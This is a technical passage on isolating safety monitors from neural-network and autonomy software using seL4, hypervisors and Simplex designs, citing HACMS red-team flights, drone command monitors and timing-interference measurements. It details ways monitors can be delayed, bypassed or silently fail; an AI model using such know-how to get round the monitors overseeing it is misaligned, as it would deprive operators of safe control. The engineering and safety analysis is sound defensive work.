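- **Start-up code.** The program that creates the partitions has access to all available memory. The developers had proved a detailed model of this program correct, but not the program itself.
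- **Devices with direct memory access.** seL4 can use the hardware unit that limits which addresses such devices reach, but Rockwell Collins reports that the project's verification did not cover this unit. A monitor beside an AI container with a GPU would depend on it.
- **Processor type.** Each proof applies to particular processors. The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel chip, and when the project ended, the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had gaps. The developers have since verified a version for those processors.

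DARPA's online case study *HACMS* claims that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in the camera's partition. That overstates what the team had proved for the helicopter's processor, so the attack tests are important evidence in their own right.

### The red-team tests

DARPA hired a red team of professional security testers to attack both aircraft at each stage. Cofer and colleagues report that the team had all the design documents, source code and compiled programs.

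| Stage | Where the red team started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Outside the aircraft | Took over the quadcopter easily and the helicopter within an hour |
| After Phase 1 | Mostly outside the aircraft | Found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts |
| After Phases 2 and 3 | Also in non-critical software on board | Found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | In the camera's Linux guest, and through an infected maintenance device | Compromised non-critical software, but the helicopter flew normally |
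| Quadcopter in flight, April 2017 | In the camera's Linux guest | Crashed the camera software, but ground control continued |

Phase 1 put the helicopter's old software in a single guest, Phase 2 introduced the separate partitions, and Phase 3 extended the work to the flight computer. In July 2015 Boeing flew the Phase 2 version to check that it still handled normally. According to DARPA, the red team later had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The project then gave the team control of the camera's guest, but the team could not get out of that partition on the ground or in the air.

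The flight in February 2017 tested two attacks. In one, a virus entered the data recorder's guest and tried to disable the camera. The virus had worked on the original software, but on seL4 it could not leave the recorder's partition. In the other, Boeing had altered the camera software to report a false position outside the geofence while the helicopter was in a mode that makes it circle whatever the camera is pointed at.

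Memory isolation would not have stopped the second attack, because the false position travelled through a permitted channel. The geofence had to detect that the helicopter was heading out of bounds and override the command. Cofer and colleagues report that the rebuilt software defeated both attacks. The geofence kept running and detected a wrong output from software that had not crashed, which a watchdog timer could not have detected. However, the geofence shared a processor, a kernel and a power supply with the compromised guests. If the mission computer had failed completely, the flight computer would presumably have kept flying the helicopter without a geofence until the safety pilot took over.

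The developers' article says the safety pilot did not touch the controls during the flight. DARPA mentions two test pilots, who noticed no difference from the old software.

The red team found no failures of isolation in the verified components and called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" in its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. The project treated radio jamming and flooding of the radio link as out of scope because no software on board can prevent them.

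### What attacks show about accidents

A failed attack is better evidence of memory isolation than a crash the monitor survived. An attacker who controls a Linux guest can use the source code and try every address, whereas a bug writes only to the addresses it happens to produce. If that attacker cannot reach the monitor's memory, a crashing AI container is very unlikely to reach it.

The quadcopter demonstration also included an attack that resembled an accidental runaway process. From inside the Linux guest, the attackers started a program that endlessly copied itself to use up the computer's processing capacity. This crashed the guest and the camera software, but the commands and telemetry, which ran in other partitions on the same computer, continued as usual. An operator on the ground then sent a restart command, and the guest and camera were working again within seconds. Two ordinary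 containers on one Linux kernel could easily have fared worse, as the earlier examples of memory leaks and looping threads showed.

This is the best evidence from HACMS on accidental failures, but it is a single demonstration. Rockwell Collins gives no figures for how late the other partitions ran while the guest was overloaded, so the test shows that they kept running but not that they met deadlines like the warehouse robot's. The report describes no automatic monitor that detected the crash, and an operator ordered the restart.

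The attacks also started in software that the team already distrusted. Accidental faults can begin anywhere, including in the monitor, and a partition does not protect a program from its own bugs. Boeing's engineers had a bug like this in a component written in Ivory, the language meant to prevent memory errors. Two tools had generated different definitions of the same data structure, one with room for 67 bytes of text and the other with room for 300. When the program cleared the text, it wrote more than 200 zeros past the end and crashed. If this had happened in a monitor in flight, seL4 would have protected the other partitions, but the monitor would still have crashed.

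Ivory can also produce a wrong answer where a program would otherwise crash. It wraps any out-of-bounds array index back into range, so a program that tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten gets the first. According to Rockwell Collins, this can cause errors that are hard to find. Because the program keeps running, no watchdog would detect the fault, so a monitor written in Ivory would need tests with known answers, as a monitor model on a GPU does.

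### Why proofs about memory do not limit delay

Integrity and confidentiality concern spatial isolation, so a program stuck in a loop can satisfy both and still prevent the monitor from running. Any limit on that delay has to come from the scheduler, the priorities and the hardware, which the proofs cover less fully.

In Phase 2, a high-priority communication driver on the quadcopter did not properly clear its interrupt, so the hardware kept raising it. Other tasks fell behind until the quadcopter failed. The bug appeared only under heavy load, and the team diagnosed and fixed it two weeks before the Phase 2 demonstration, after at least a month of one person's work. Rockwell Collins does not record which computer the driver ran on, but on either one, a monitor with a lower priority than the driver would have fallen behind too.

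A faulty driver can also make a monitor measure time incorrectly. The project's timer driver for seL4 ran 33 per cent slow in one case and almost 10 per cent slow in another. The warehouse robot's monitor needs up to 180 milliseconds to detect a halted AI container. With a timer that ran 33 per cent slow, detection would take up to about 270 milliseconds, and the robot would brake after 370 milliseconds instead of 280, exceeding its limit of 300.

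The kernel itself can delay an urgent monitor. seL4 turns interrupts off while it works, so the monitor may have to wait while the kernel finishes a request from a less important program. Most requests take a few microseconds, and the developers added points in the few long ones where the kernel stops to check for interrupts. They then calculated a worst case of 1 millisecond on an ARM11 processor running at 572 MHz, for systems that do no lengthy kernel operations after start-up. That would use a twentieth of the robot's 20 spare milliseconds. But the figure is not a guaranteed limit for the newer processors that HACMS used, because ARM stopped publishing the timing details needed for this calculation. Rockwell Collins nevertheless states that seL4 provided guaranteed isolation in time as well as memory on the helicopter, which goes further than the published analysis.

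Communication can also delay the monitor. If the monitor calls a function in the AI's partition and waits for the answer, a failed or malicious AI program might never reply. The HACMS team avoided this by putting a small go-between component with a message queue between two partitions, so that both call the go-between and neither calls the other. For each go-between, the team's tools generated a proof that calls to it always finish, even if the queue is full or empty. The go-between must have a higher priority than both partitions, or a priority inversion like Pathfinder's could occur.

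seL4's developers have since worked on time directly. In November 2019 they added scheduling contexts to the main version of the kernel. A scheduling context gives a thread a budget of processor time per period, such as 15 milliseconds in every 20, so a looping program runs out of budget and the kernel can run something else. The developers have not finished verifying this version, and the proof for its C code is due in the third quarter of 2027. Until then, designers have to choose between the full proofs and the enforced budgets.

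Verification is still in progress for time protection, which aims to stop one partition from affecting another's speed through shared hardware such as caches, and it will need support from processor makers. The existing proofs also cover only a kernel running on a single core, which matters because few AI systems fit on one core. For machines with several cores, the developers have been working since 2024 on a static multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, but they have not completed its proof.

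### Autonomy software and command monitors in 2025

Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, ran into the single-core limit when it moved newer software to seL4. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes RapidEdge, a Collins product that plans missions for groups of drones and sends each drone's autopilot guidance commands such as airspeed and bank angle. Collins normally delivers RapidEdge as a Linux container. For this project, part of a later programme called PROVERS, its engineers ran the software unmodified in a Linux guest on seL4.

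The guest ran on a real processor board while a simulator supplied the aircraft and their sensors. The simulated drones completed a surveillance mission and behaved as in an earlier flight demonstration. RapidEdge needs several cores to perform well, but seL4's multicore support was not ready, so only one guest ran on the board. The simulator ran two other RapidEdge programs that did not fit on the core.

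This is close to the arrangement a safety monitor needs, with complicated autonomy software in a container on one side of a verified boundary. But the monitor was still missing, and Cofer lists a "behavior monitor" among the features planned for later phases, along with a firewall and support for several cores. The demonstration showed that existing software can move onto seL4 without changes, but it did not include a test in which that software crashed or looped.

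Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) did add a monitor, DATUM, in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*. They point out that the HACMS aircraft checked whether a command was genuine and well-formed, but generally not whether it was sensible. For example, a genuine command can still release a drone's parachute while the drone is climbing. DATUM checks each command against rules about its values, its place in the sequence of commands and the drone's current state, and passes it to the flight software only if it satisfies them.

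The design puts the network software in one Linux guest and the flight software in another, with seL4 between them. An attacker who takes over the network software can still send commands but cannot bypass the monitor. In simulation, DATUM detected all three kinds of harmful command tested. The researchers measured average message delay and memory use with two widely used flight programs, ArduPilot and PX4.

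| Set-up | ArduPilot delay | PX4 delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Linux system | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| Two guests on seL4 | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| Two guests and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

The monitor added only about 0.25 milliseconds and 14 MB. Splitting the system between two guests added much more overhead, especially for PX4. Amorim and colleagues attribute most of that to how their guests exchange messages, with a program repeatedly checking shared memory for new data, and they expect a better implementation to be faster. Even the slowest result would fit within the robot's 20 spare milliseconds, but these are averages from a simulator, and a monitor has to be judged by its worst-case timing.

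The study did not test crashes or hangs, and the design might handle some of them badly. DATUM is on the flight software's side of the boundary and appears to share its Linux guest, so a kernel panic there would stop both. If only DATUM crashed, the flight software would presumably receive no further commands and continue its current mission. That would block harmful commands, but also an order to land. Even a working monitor can block a needed command. The researchers give the example of a skilled pilot who deliberately breaks the parachute rules to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

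## A neural controller and its safety monitor in two virtual machines on one chip

Researchers at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, Italy, put a neural controller and its safety monitor in separate virtual machines on one chip. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes this design on a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. In each, the neural network runs on Linux in one virtual machine, and the other contains the safety monitor, a simpler controller and the connection to the motors. By comparison, Collins ran its drone software on seL4 without a monitor, and the DATUM monitor appears to share a Linux guest with the flight software it protects.

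The team treats the neural network as untrustworthy because it can give a wrong answer to an unfamiliar input and the software beneath it is large and hard to predict. Deep-learning libraries and graphics processors are designed for a short average response time, so a single response can take much longer than usual.

### The Simplex architecture

The design follows the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time and performs well, but nobody can guarantee its behaviour. A safe controller performs less well but is simple enough to analyse. A safety monitor watches the machine and selects which controller's commands reach the motors. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

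The complex controller doesn't have to be proven safe, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the safe controller. However, the monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the machine. The engineers therefore have to work out in advance which situations the safe controller can handle, and set the switching rule so that the machine never leaves them.

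The machine in Pisa is a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a horizontal arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the pole upright. Its safe state is a balanced pole, so something has to keep calculating motor commands.

### One core for the monitor, three for the network

Both machines use a hypervisor called CLARE, from Accelerat, which employs three of the researchers. It gives each virtual machine its own processors, memory and devices. It also divides the cache and limits memory traffic to reduce the delays the virtual machines cause each other. The pendulum's chip has four main processor cores, divided as follows.

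| | Neural network's side | Monitor's side |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | PetaLinux, a version of Linux | Erika3, a small real-time system |
| Processor cores | 3 | 1 |
| Memory | 2 GB | 256 MB |
| Access to the pendulum's sensors and motor | None | All |

The Linux side receives the pendulum's position and speed as a message and sends back a suggested motor voltage. It has no other way to affect the pendulum, so the monitor's side can discard a bad suggestion without cooperation from Linux. Four tasks run on the monitor's side, and each must finish before it is due to run again.

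| Task | Runs every | Priority | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyMonitor | 2 ms | Highest | Checks the pendulum's stability and whether Linux is still replying |
| Control | 4 ms | Second | Reads the sensors, exchanges messages with Linux, runs the safe controller and drives the motor |
| Stream | 10 ms | Third | Sends data to a display |
| Interface | 20 ms | Lowest | Runs part of the switching logic |

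The safe controller calculates a command in every pass of the Control task, even when the network is in charge, so a replacement is always ready.

### How the monitor notices that Linux has gone silent

The network's suggestions arrive in a shared slot that holds only the latest message. If Linux crashes, the final suggestion stays in the slot. A Control task that simply read the slot would keep applying the same voltage, much as the Camry held its throttle at the last position Task X had calculated.

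To prevent this, the monitor performs a freshness check, which tests whether the slot contains a new message. The network's output also serves as a heartbeat, because the Linux program has to read the pendulum's state, run the network and write an answer before a new message appears. A hang at any of these steps stops the messages. A separate heartbeat program could have the same weakness as Toyota's timer interrupt.

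Nesti and colleagues do not say how long the monitor waits without a signal before it reports a halt. If it waits one 4-millisecond period, it detects a halt within 6 milliseconds, because it checks every 2 milliseconds. The Control task may need up to 4 milliseconds more to apply the decision, so the pendulum could run on an old command for about 10 milliseconds.

The check also catches Linux when it is running but late. The team measured 10,000 round trips from the monitor's side to the network and back. The fastest took 0.289 milliseconds and the slowest 3.976, which leaves about 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond period. The steps on the monitor's side take at most 13 microseconds in total, so nearly all the variation came from Linux, the network and the exchange of messages. At one round trip per period, 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds of operation, and a longer run could easily include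 a reply that misses the deadline. That would be harmless if the monitor switched controllers in time. The journal version of the study, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), gives the same timing figures.

### The stability test

A fresh message can still contain a bad command, so the monitor also checks the pendulum's state, x, which consists of the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which those angles change. A state is recoverable if the safe controller can bring the pole back upright from it.

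No formula gives the exact set of recoverable states. The team approximated it from the inside with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions. A state lies inside the ellipsoid if

x'Px < 1,

where P is a four-by-four table of weights and x' is the same list of numbers written as a row. The calculation multiplies the four numbers together in pairs, weights each product and adds them up. An optimisation program chose the weights that make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The result works as an instability index. It is 0 when the pole is balanced and approaches 1 as the pendulum nears the edge of the ellipsoid.

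A simplified example with invented weights uses only the pole's tilt in degrees and its speed in degrees per second:

index = (tilt / 20)² + (speed / 100)².

A pole tilted by 10 degrees and moving at 50 degrees per second scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the network stays in control. At 16 degrees and 70 degrees per second, the score is 1.13 and the monitor switches to the safe controller. The real weights can also apply to products of different measurements, such as tilt times speed, so that a leaning pole scores higher if it is still falling than if it is coming back up.

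The monitor returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. In the example, a tilt of 4 degrees at 20 degrees per second gives an index of 0.08, so the network would regain control. The index grows with the square of the distance from balance, so an index below 0.1 means the pendulum is within about a third of the distance to the edge. If the monitor used a single threshold of 1 for switching in both directions, control could pass between the two controllers many times a second, which can itself make a system unstable.

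The researchers tested this by pushing the pendulum. The network's commands drove it towards instability, so the monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pendulum until the network could take over again. Computing the index took less than 0.4 microseconds.

The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the test. First, it checks only the present state, so in principle one bad command could take the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state beyond recovery before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the state one step ahead. The team left out this prediction because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was conservative and the problem never appeared in their experiments. Second, the ellipsoid might contain unrecoverable states. The team found none when they simulated points along its boundary while varying the pendulum's physical parameters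 by 5 per cent, which is good evidence but, as they say, not an absolute guarantee.

### A rover with three safety zones

The second machine is a rover that drives along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Its monitor uses a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances ten times a second. The monitor's virtual machine controls the lidar and the motors. The other virtual machine has the camera, an internet connection and the neural network, which suggests a speed and a turning rate.

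The monitor reduces each scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. It does not use the camera, because lighting and perspective make distances from images less reliable. It passes the three distances to the network through a memory buffer that the Linux guest can read but not change. A second buffer carries the network's command back.

Nobody could easily write equations for every danger in a corridor, so the monitor uses zones around the rover instead of an ellipsoid.

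| Nearest obstacle | Response |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | Network's command goes through unchanged |
| Zone 1, the outermost | Speed limited to 1.5 m/s |
| Zone 2 | Speed limited to 1 m/s |
| Zone 3, the innermost | Rover stops until a human operator acknowledges |

The rover can travel at about 3 metres per second, but the network normally commands at most 1, so in ordinary driving only the stop in zone 3 has any effect. To test the front zones, the team replaced the network's output with a constant command near top speed and sent the rover towards an obstacle. The zones slowed and stopped it without a collision.

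The side zones give weaker protection. The corridor is only about 2 metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. The team made them smaller, reasoning that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. Part of the monitor's protection therefore relies on the behaviour of the network it is supposed to check.

In one test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond period. In another, the researchers sent a message over the internet connection that doubled the neural network's speed command, as an attacker might. The rover drove at up to 2 metres per second, a speed the network had not been trained at, and weaved down the corridor. It came close enough to the walls to trigger zone 1 and briefly zone 2, which limited its speed, and it finished the course without a safety stop.

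The doubled-speed test supports the zones but not the hypervisor's isolation, because the simulated attacker changed a number inside the Linux guest and never tried to reach the other virtual machine. Nesti and colleagues present it as evidence for both. Both tests, like the push to the pendulum, show that a working monitor can correct a neural network that is still running.

More than 99 per cent of 10,000 measured communication round trips between the virtual machines took 10 microseconds or less. A complete pass, including the network's calculation, stayed within the 100-millisecond period in all 3,000 measurements.

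### How far the rover travels before it brakes

If the rover's Linux guest crashes, the last speed command remains in the buffer. The monitor's program waits for a new command on each pass, and a timer keeps it from waiting forever. The paper does not specify what the rover does when the timer runs out or how many missing commands it tolerates.

The timing condition from the beginning gives an estimate. The monitor checks every 100 milliseconds, so P is 100. Assume that it tolerates 100 milliseconds of silence, so W is also 100. This tolerance is an assumption and not a figure from the study. The monitor then detects a halt within 200 milliseconds, and at 3 metres per second the rover covers

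3 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.6 m

before braking starts. Tolerating one missed command would require a W of just over 200 milliseconds, because the next command would be due at 200. The distance would then be more than 0.9 metres.

| Speed | Distance if a single late command counts as failure | Distance if the monitor tolerates one missed command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (network's normal maximum) | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
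| 2 m/s (doubled-speed test) | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |
| 3 m/s (rover's maximum) | 0.6 m | 0.9 m |

If the rover slowed by 3 metres per second every second (an invented figure), braking from top speed would add 1.5 metres, for a total of 2.1 metres. The real distance depends on the floor, and the team found that the wheels slid noticeably on theirs.

The zones reduce this danger because the lidar data does not pass through the crashed guest. The monitor can still detect a wall and stop the rover even before it counts the silence as a failure. But the program waits for the network's command before it evaluates the zones, so a silent guest delays every safety check until the timer expires. Evaluating the zones first would avoid that delay.

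### Crashes the Pisa team did not test

The 2025 paper reports no experiment in which the researchers crashed Linux, hung it or starved it of memory. The journal version compares the design with earlier work and lists it as the only one that meets every criterion, including handling faults in the AI components. The tests described above support this for wrong outputs. If Linux stops working, the design depends on the freshness check, the timer and the hypervisor's isolation, which are plausible safeguards but were not tested in the 2025 results. CLARE can also shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore it from a trusted backup, but the study does not evaluate this feature.

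The pendulum's monitor is better protected because it runs on a small real-time system that has little in common with Linux. On the rover, both virtual machines run Ubuntu 22.04 and ROS 2, a software framework for robots. The team chose them for their ready-made lidar and motor drivers, and removed internet access and unneeded services from the monitor's copy. The two copies still share the same bugs. For example, a kernel fault that appears a certain time after start-up could stop both virtual machines at about the same moment, which would be a common-cause failure.

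Linux also makes the monitor less predictable. The rover's monitor needed two processor cores, while the pendulum's needed one, and the researchers report that ROS 2 occasionally behaved unexpectedly, which they attribute to its complicated code. Neither prototype, as described, has an external watchdog that would stop the motors if the monitor's virtual machine failed.

*Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (2017) describes a similar design in a multicopter, with two cores for flight control and two for non-critical work such as a camera and Wi-Fi. The Jailhouse hypervisor separates them. The flight-control side runs a stripped-down Linux with real-time extensions so that existing flight software needs few changes.

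### Safety tasks inside the hypervisor

Another design puts the last safety check beneath both operating systems. *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), that splits each safety-critical job into two parts. The guest task runs on Linux in a virtual machine and does the complicated work. The hypertask is trusted code inside the hypervisor, meant to be small enough to verify. It takes a default safe action if the guest task fails to deliver a command on time.

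In each period, the system works as follows:

1. The guest task starts, and the hypervisor's timer begins to count down a time E.
2. The guest task reads the sensors and calculates a command.
3. A small checking program examines the command, replaces it if it is unsafe and tells the hypervisor that the job is complete. The hypervisor protects this program's memory from the rest of the guest.
4. If E passes without that signal, the hypervisor interrupts the guest and runs the hypertask.

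The value of E follows from the deadline. If the job must finish by D, and the hypertask can take up to R to respond, then

E = D − R.

In an invented example, a drone needs a command every 50 milliseconds, and its hypertask takes 2 milliseconds. A second, less urgent hypertask on the same processor takes 3 milliseconds and cannot be interrupted once it has started. R is then 3 + 2 = 5 milliseconds, and E is 50 − 5 = 45 milliseconds. In an earlier paper, *Mixed-Trust Scheduling*, de Niz, Andersson and colleagues choose the latest possible E to leave the guest task as much time as they can.

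A failing guest has few ways to interfere. The hypervisor has its own hardware timer, which the guest cannot reprogram. The hypertasks start from a separate list when the machine boots, so they run even if Linux never starts. A filter discards any command that the guest sends after E, because that command would be based on old sensor readings.

The checking program does the prediction that the Pisa team left out. It accepts a command only if the machine can stay safe from every state the command could lead to within one period. The hypertask reads no sensors, so its default action has to be safe in all of those states. For a drone, that action is to hover. A pendulum has no such action, because a voltage that steadies a pole leaning left would topple one leaning right. Its hypertask would have to read the sensors and calculate a response, which would add code to verify inside the hypervisor.

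Trusted code in the hypervisor can also do more damage than a monitor in its own virtual machine. The hypervisor neither interrupts a hypertask nor limits its running time, because the design assumes that hypertasks are correct. An infinite loop in one would stop Linux and every other hypertask. In the Pisa design, a looping monitor would leave the machine unprotected, but the hypervisor would keep running. The mixed-trust design also assumes a single processor core. De Niz and colleagues calculated whether randomly generated sets of tasks could meet all their deadlines. The share of sets that could do so fell as the number of tasks grew, and reached zero at about 115 tasks.

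### Experiments that crash the guest

De Niz and colleagues did test a guest crash, on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small single-board computer. They ran two tasks in a Linux guest, with periods of 1 and 2 seconds and a 10-millisecond hypertask for each. For about four seconds, both guest tasks worked normally and neither hypertask ran. Then a third program triggered a deliberate kernel panic in the guest. Neither guest task ran again, but both hypertasks ran in every later period in the trace.

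The 1-second guest task last started at 3.17 seconds, and its hypertask took the first safe action at 5.15 seconds, almost two periods later. A healthy guest task delivers its command near the start of a period, but a hypertask waits until nearly the end. An engineer therefore has to allow for two periods without a command rather than one.

The warehouse robot is due a command every 50 milliseconds and could go almost 100 milliseconds without one. Adding 100 milliseconds for the brakes brings the total to almost 200 milliseconds, compared with 280 for the heartbeat design, but a single late command would now stop the robot.

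The team then applied the method to a drone, using the real mission and flight computers connected to a simulated aircraft. Every 50 milliseconds, the mission computer sends the flight computer a direction and speed. When the mission computer's Linux guest failed, the hypertask sent a speed of zero instead, and the drone hovered. A project page from SEI includes a video in which a drone keeps hovering after the kernel crashes. The separate flight computer, which keeps the drone stable, ran throughout. The demonstration therefore shows that the mission computer can still issue a safe command after a crash, but not that a hypertask can fly a drone.

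*Ringmaster* (2026) uses TrustZone, a protected mode on ARM processors that keeps selected programs separate from the main operating system. The researchers put a drone's route planner in this protected area and tried to make the drone hit an obstacle. They killed a helper program, used up the system's resources and finally crashed Linux entirely, but the drone avoided the obstacle each time. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, killing it was enough to make the drone fail the test. The protected program was the planner, not a monitor, but it needed the same isolation a monitor would.

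*Quest-V* (2013) shows how the same kind of backup can fail when partitions lack guaranteed processor time. In a driving simulator, an AI program steered a car, with a standby copy in a separate partition. The test simulated a fault affecting the first copy's whole partition. On the paper's own system, which guarantees partitions processor time, the test was meant to show the standby taking over. With Linux guests on Xen, a general-purpose hypervisor, a program that hogged the processor made the standby run late even though it had its own virtual machine, and the car's path changed. Xen could not guarantee its guests a share of processor time quickly enough for driving. The software dates from around 2012, so the result is weak evidence about current versions of Xen.

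All of these tests relied on the hypervisor, the layer beneath the partitions, to keep working. Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022) tested the hypervisor itself in *Certify the Uncertified*. They ran Linux and FreeRTOS, a small real-time system, side by side on a two-core board under Jailhouse, the hypervisor used on the multicopter. To imitate temporary hardware faults, they flipped random bits in the processor's registers while Jailhouse was handling requests from the FreeRTOS core.

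With one flipped bit in every hundred calls, FreeRTOS kept working in most of the one-minute tests. In about 30 per cent, the fault spread and the entire system panicked. In a few, the hypervisor shut down only the core running FreeRTOS, and Linux kept running. Faults were far more frequent than in normal use, so 30 per cent is not an estimate of how often the system would panic in a car. The hypervisor, Jailhouse, was also still in beta, and others may handle such faults better.

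With more frequent and larger faults, the FreeRTOS partition sometimes started but did nothing, while Jailhouse still listed it as running. If that partition had held a safety monitor, an operator relying on the hypervisor's status would have believed the machine was protected. A fail-closed enable signal from the monitor to the motors would have detected the failure. The circuit that checks the signal would have to sit outside the chip to catch the panics as well, because they stopped both partitions at once.

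## Timing interference between partitions, measured on a robot arm

Partitions share a cache, a path to main memory and a cooling system even when the hypervisor works perfectly. A busy AI container can use these so heavily that it delays the monitor without reading or writing any of the monitor's data. The Pisa team chose a hypervisor that limits this interference. In *Jiao*, Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference partitions make on an industrial robot arm.

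### How a busy partition slows another

Main memory is much slower than a processor core, so a chip keeps recently used data in caches. On most multicore chips, each core has its own small cache and all the cores share a larger one. When the shared cache is full, new data replaces old data, whichever partition the old data belonged to. An AI container that streams camera images through the cache therefore pushes out the monitor's data, and the monitor has to fetch it from main memory again.

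Main memory can deliver only a certain amount of data per second, known as its bandwidth. If the AI container requests more data than that, requests queue up and the monitor's requests have to wait. Cameras, network cards and graphics processors copy data by direct memory access, so they can fill the queue even while the processor cores are idle. Heat can also cause interference, but it takes longer to build up. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to avoid damage, which may slow cores in several partitions at once.

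In a hypothetical example, a monitor needs 1 millisecond of calculation per check and reads 40,000 pieces of data, which normally sit in the shared cache.

| What the AI partition is doing | Time per read | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 ns | 1.4 ms |
| Pushing the monitor's data out of the cache | 100 ns | 5.0 ms |
| Also filling the queue for main memory | 200 ns | 9.0 ms |
| Also heating the chip until the cores run at half speed | 200 ns | 10.0 ms |

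The check takes seven times as long, even though the monitor has its own core and its memory is intact. The extra 8.6 milliseconds would use nearly half of the 20 milliseconds the warehouse robot had to spare.

Partitions can also interfere through less obvious shared hardware. Kiszka (2015), in *Hard Partitioning for Linux*, warns that partitions on the Banana Pi, a small single-board computer, share the controls that switch device clocks on and off. A partition that turned off the wrong clock could presumably stop a device that another partition needs.

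### Dedicated cores, cache colouring and bandwidth limits

The simplest countermeasure is to give each partition its own cores. Jailhouse, whose lead developer is Kiszka, does this. It is the Siemens hypervisor that separated flight control from the camera and Wi-Fi on the multicopter. Linux starts first and loads Jailhouse, which takes control of the hardware and turns the running Linux into its first partition. To make room for another partition, Jailhouse takes cores, memory and devices away from Linux. It has no scheduler, and no partition ever has to wait for another to give up a core.

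Jailhouse's developers measured the remaining interference on the type of board that the multicopter used. In *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)*, they describe sending a signal to a tiny program in its own partition and timing the reply. The slowest reply took 0.50 microseconds without the hypervisor, 2.94 with it, and 5.56 with it while the other partition was busy. These delays are far too short to matter to the warehouse robot. But the program was only a few instructions long and hardly used main memory, so a monitor that reads a lot of data could be delayed much more. The developers warn that heavy traffic on the shared memory path can slow a partition significantly.

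Cache colouring divides the shared cache without special hardware. Part of a memory address determines where in the cache the data can go. The hypervisor hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and pages that compete for the same places in the cache have the same "colour". If the hypervisor never gives the monitor and the AI container pages of the same colour, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

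For example, a 1 MB cache that offers 16 possible positions for each piece of data has

1 MB / (16 × 4 KB) = 16 colours.

Giving the monitor four colours reserves 256 KB of cache for it. It also reserves a quarter of main memory, because a quarter of all pages have those colours, and the monitor may need only a small part of it. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) compares the hypervisors Jailhouse, seL4, Bao and Xen. Bao has colouring built in, for its own memory as well as its guests', while Xen needs a separate patch. Some Intel processors can divide the cache in hardware instead, and by 2015 Kiszka had code for this ready to add to Jailhouse.

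A bandwidth limit gives each core a budget of memory requests per period. Suppose that main memory can always serve at least 40,000 requests per millisecond. The monitor's core gets a budget of 4,000, and the AI container's three cores get 10,000 each. If an AI core uses up its budget after 0.4 milliseconds, a hardware counter interrupts it, and the hypervisor pauses the core until the next millisecond begins. The total never exceeds 34,000, so memory can always serve the monitor's requests. However, the limit slows the AI container, and the cores' counters don't count what a graphics processor or camera copies directly, so those devices need their own limits.

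Heat needs a different approach. The designer can fix the clock at a speed the chip can sustain on the hottest day, or test the monitor at the lowest speed the chip might drop to.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency addressed these concerns in its 2022 guidance on multicore processors, AMC 20-193, and the US regulator has a matching document. Under this guidance, the manufacturer is expected to identify every interference channel, meaning any shared part of the chip through which one program could affect another, and to verify that the countermeasures work. If the platform properly separates its partitions in both time and resources, the manufacturer may test each program on its own. Otherwise it must measure the longest running times with all the software running together. The manufacturer is also expected to explain how the equipment will detect and handle failures inside the processor,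 and may use a "safety net" outside the chip to do this. All of these requirements would be relevant to a safety monitor that shares a chip with an AI system.

### Ten minutes of a robot arm's control signals

Yen and colleagues built their system, Jiao, on Jailhouse and tested it on a chip with four main processor cores and a separate core for real-time work. A controller sent commands to a six-joint robot arm 1,000 times a second over EtherCAT, a network for industrial machines. In the baseline, the control software ran without partitions alongside a production robot's perception programs and other work. The researchers then separated the control software from the rest and replayed the same work.

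The researchers recorded ten minutes of network traffic in each case, about 1.2 million messages, and calculated the length of each control cycle from the message times. Jitter is the difference between a cycle's length and the median length, which was almost exactly 1 millisecond.

| Measure | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the jitter | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
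| Jitter exceeded in 1 per cent of cycles | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Largest jitter | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles with more than 50 µs of jitter | 2.04% | None |
| Missed cycles | None | None |

Without partitions, jitter of more than 50 microseconds occurred about 40 times a second. For a controller coordinating six joints, a timing error of up to a third of a cycle can make the motion less precise. These delays would barely affect the warehouse robot's monitor, because even the largest is less than 2 per cent of its 20 spare milliseconds. Neither set-up missed a cycle, which the study defines as a gap of more than 2 milliseconds between commands.

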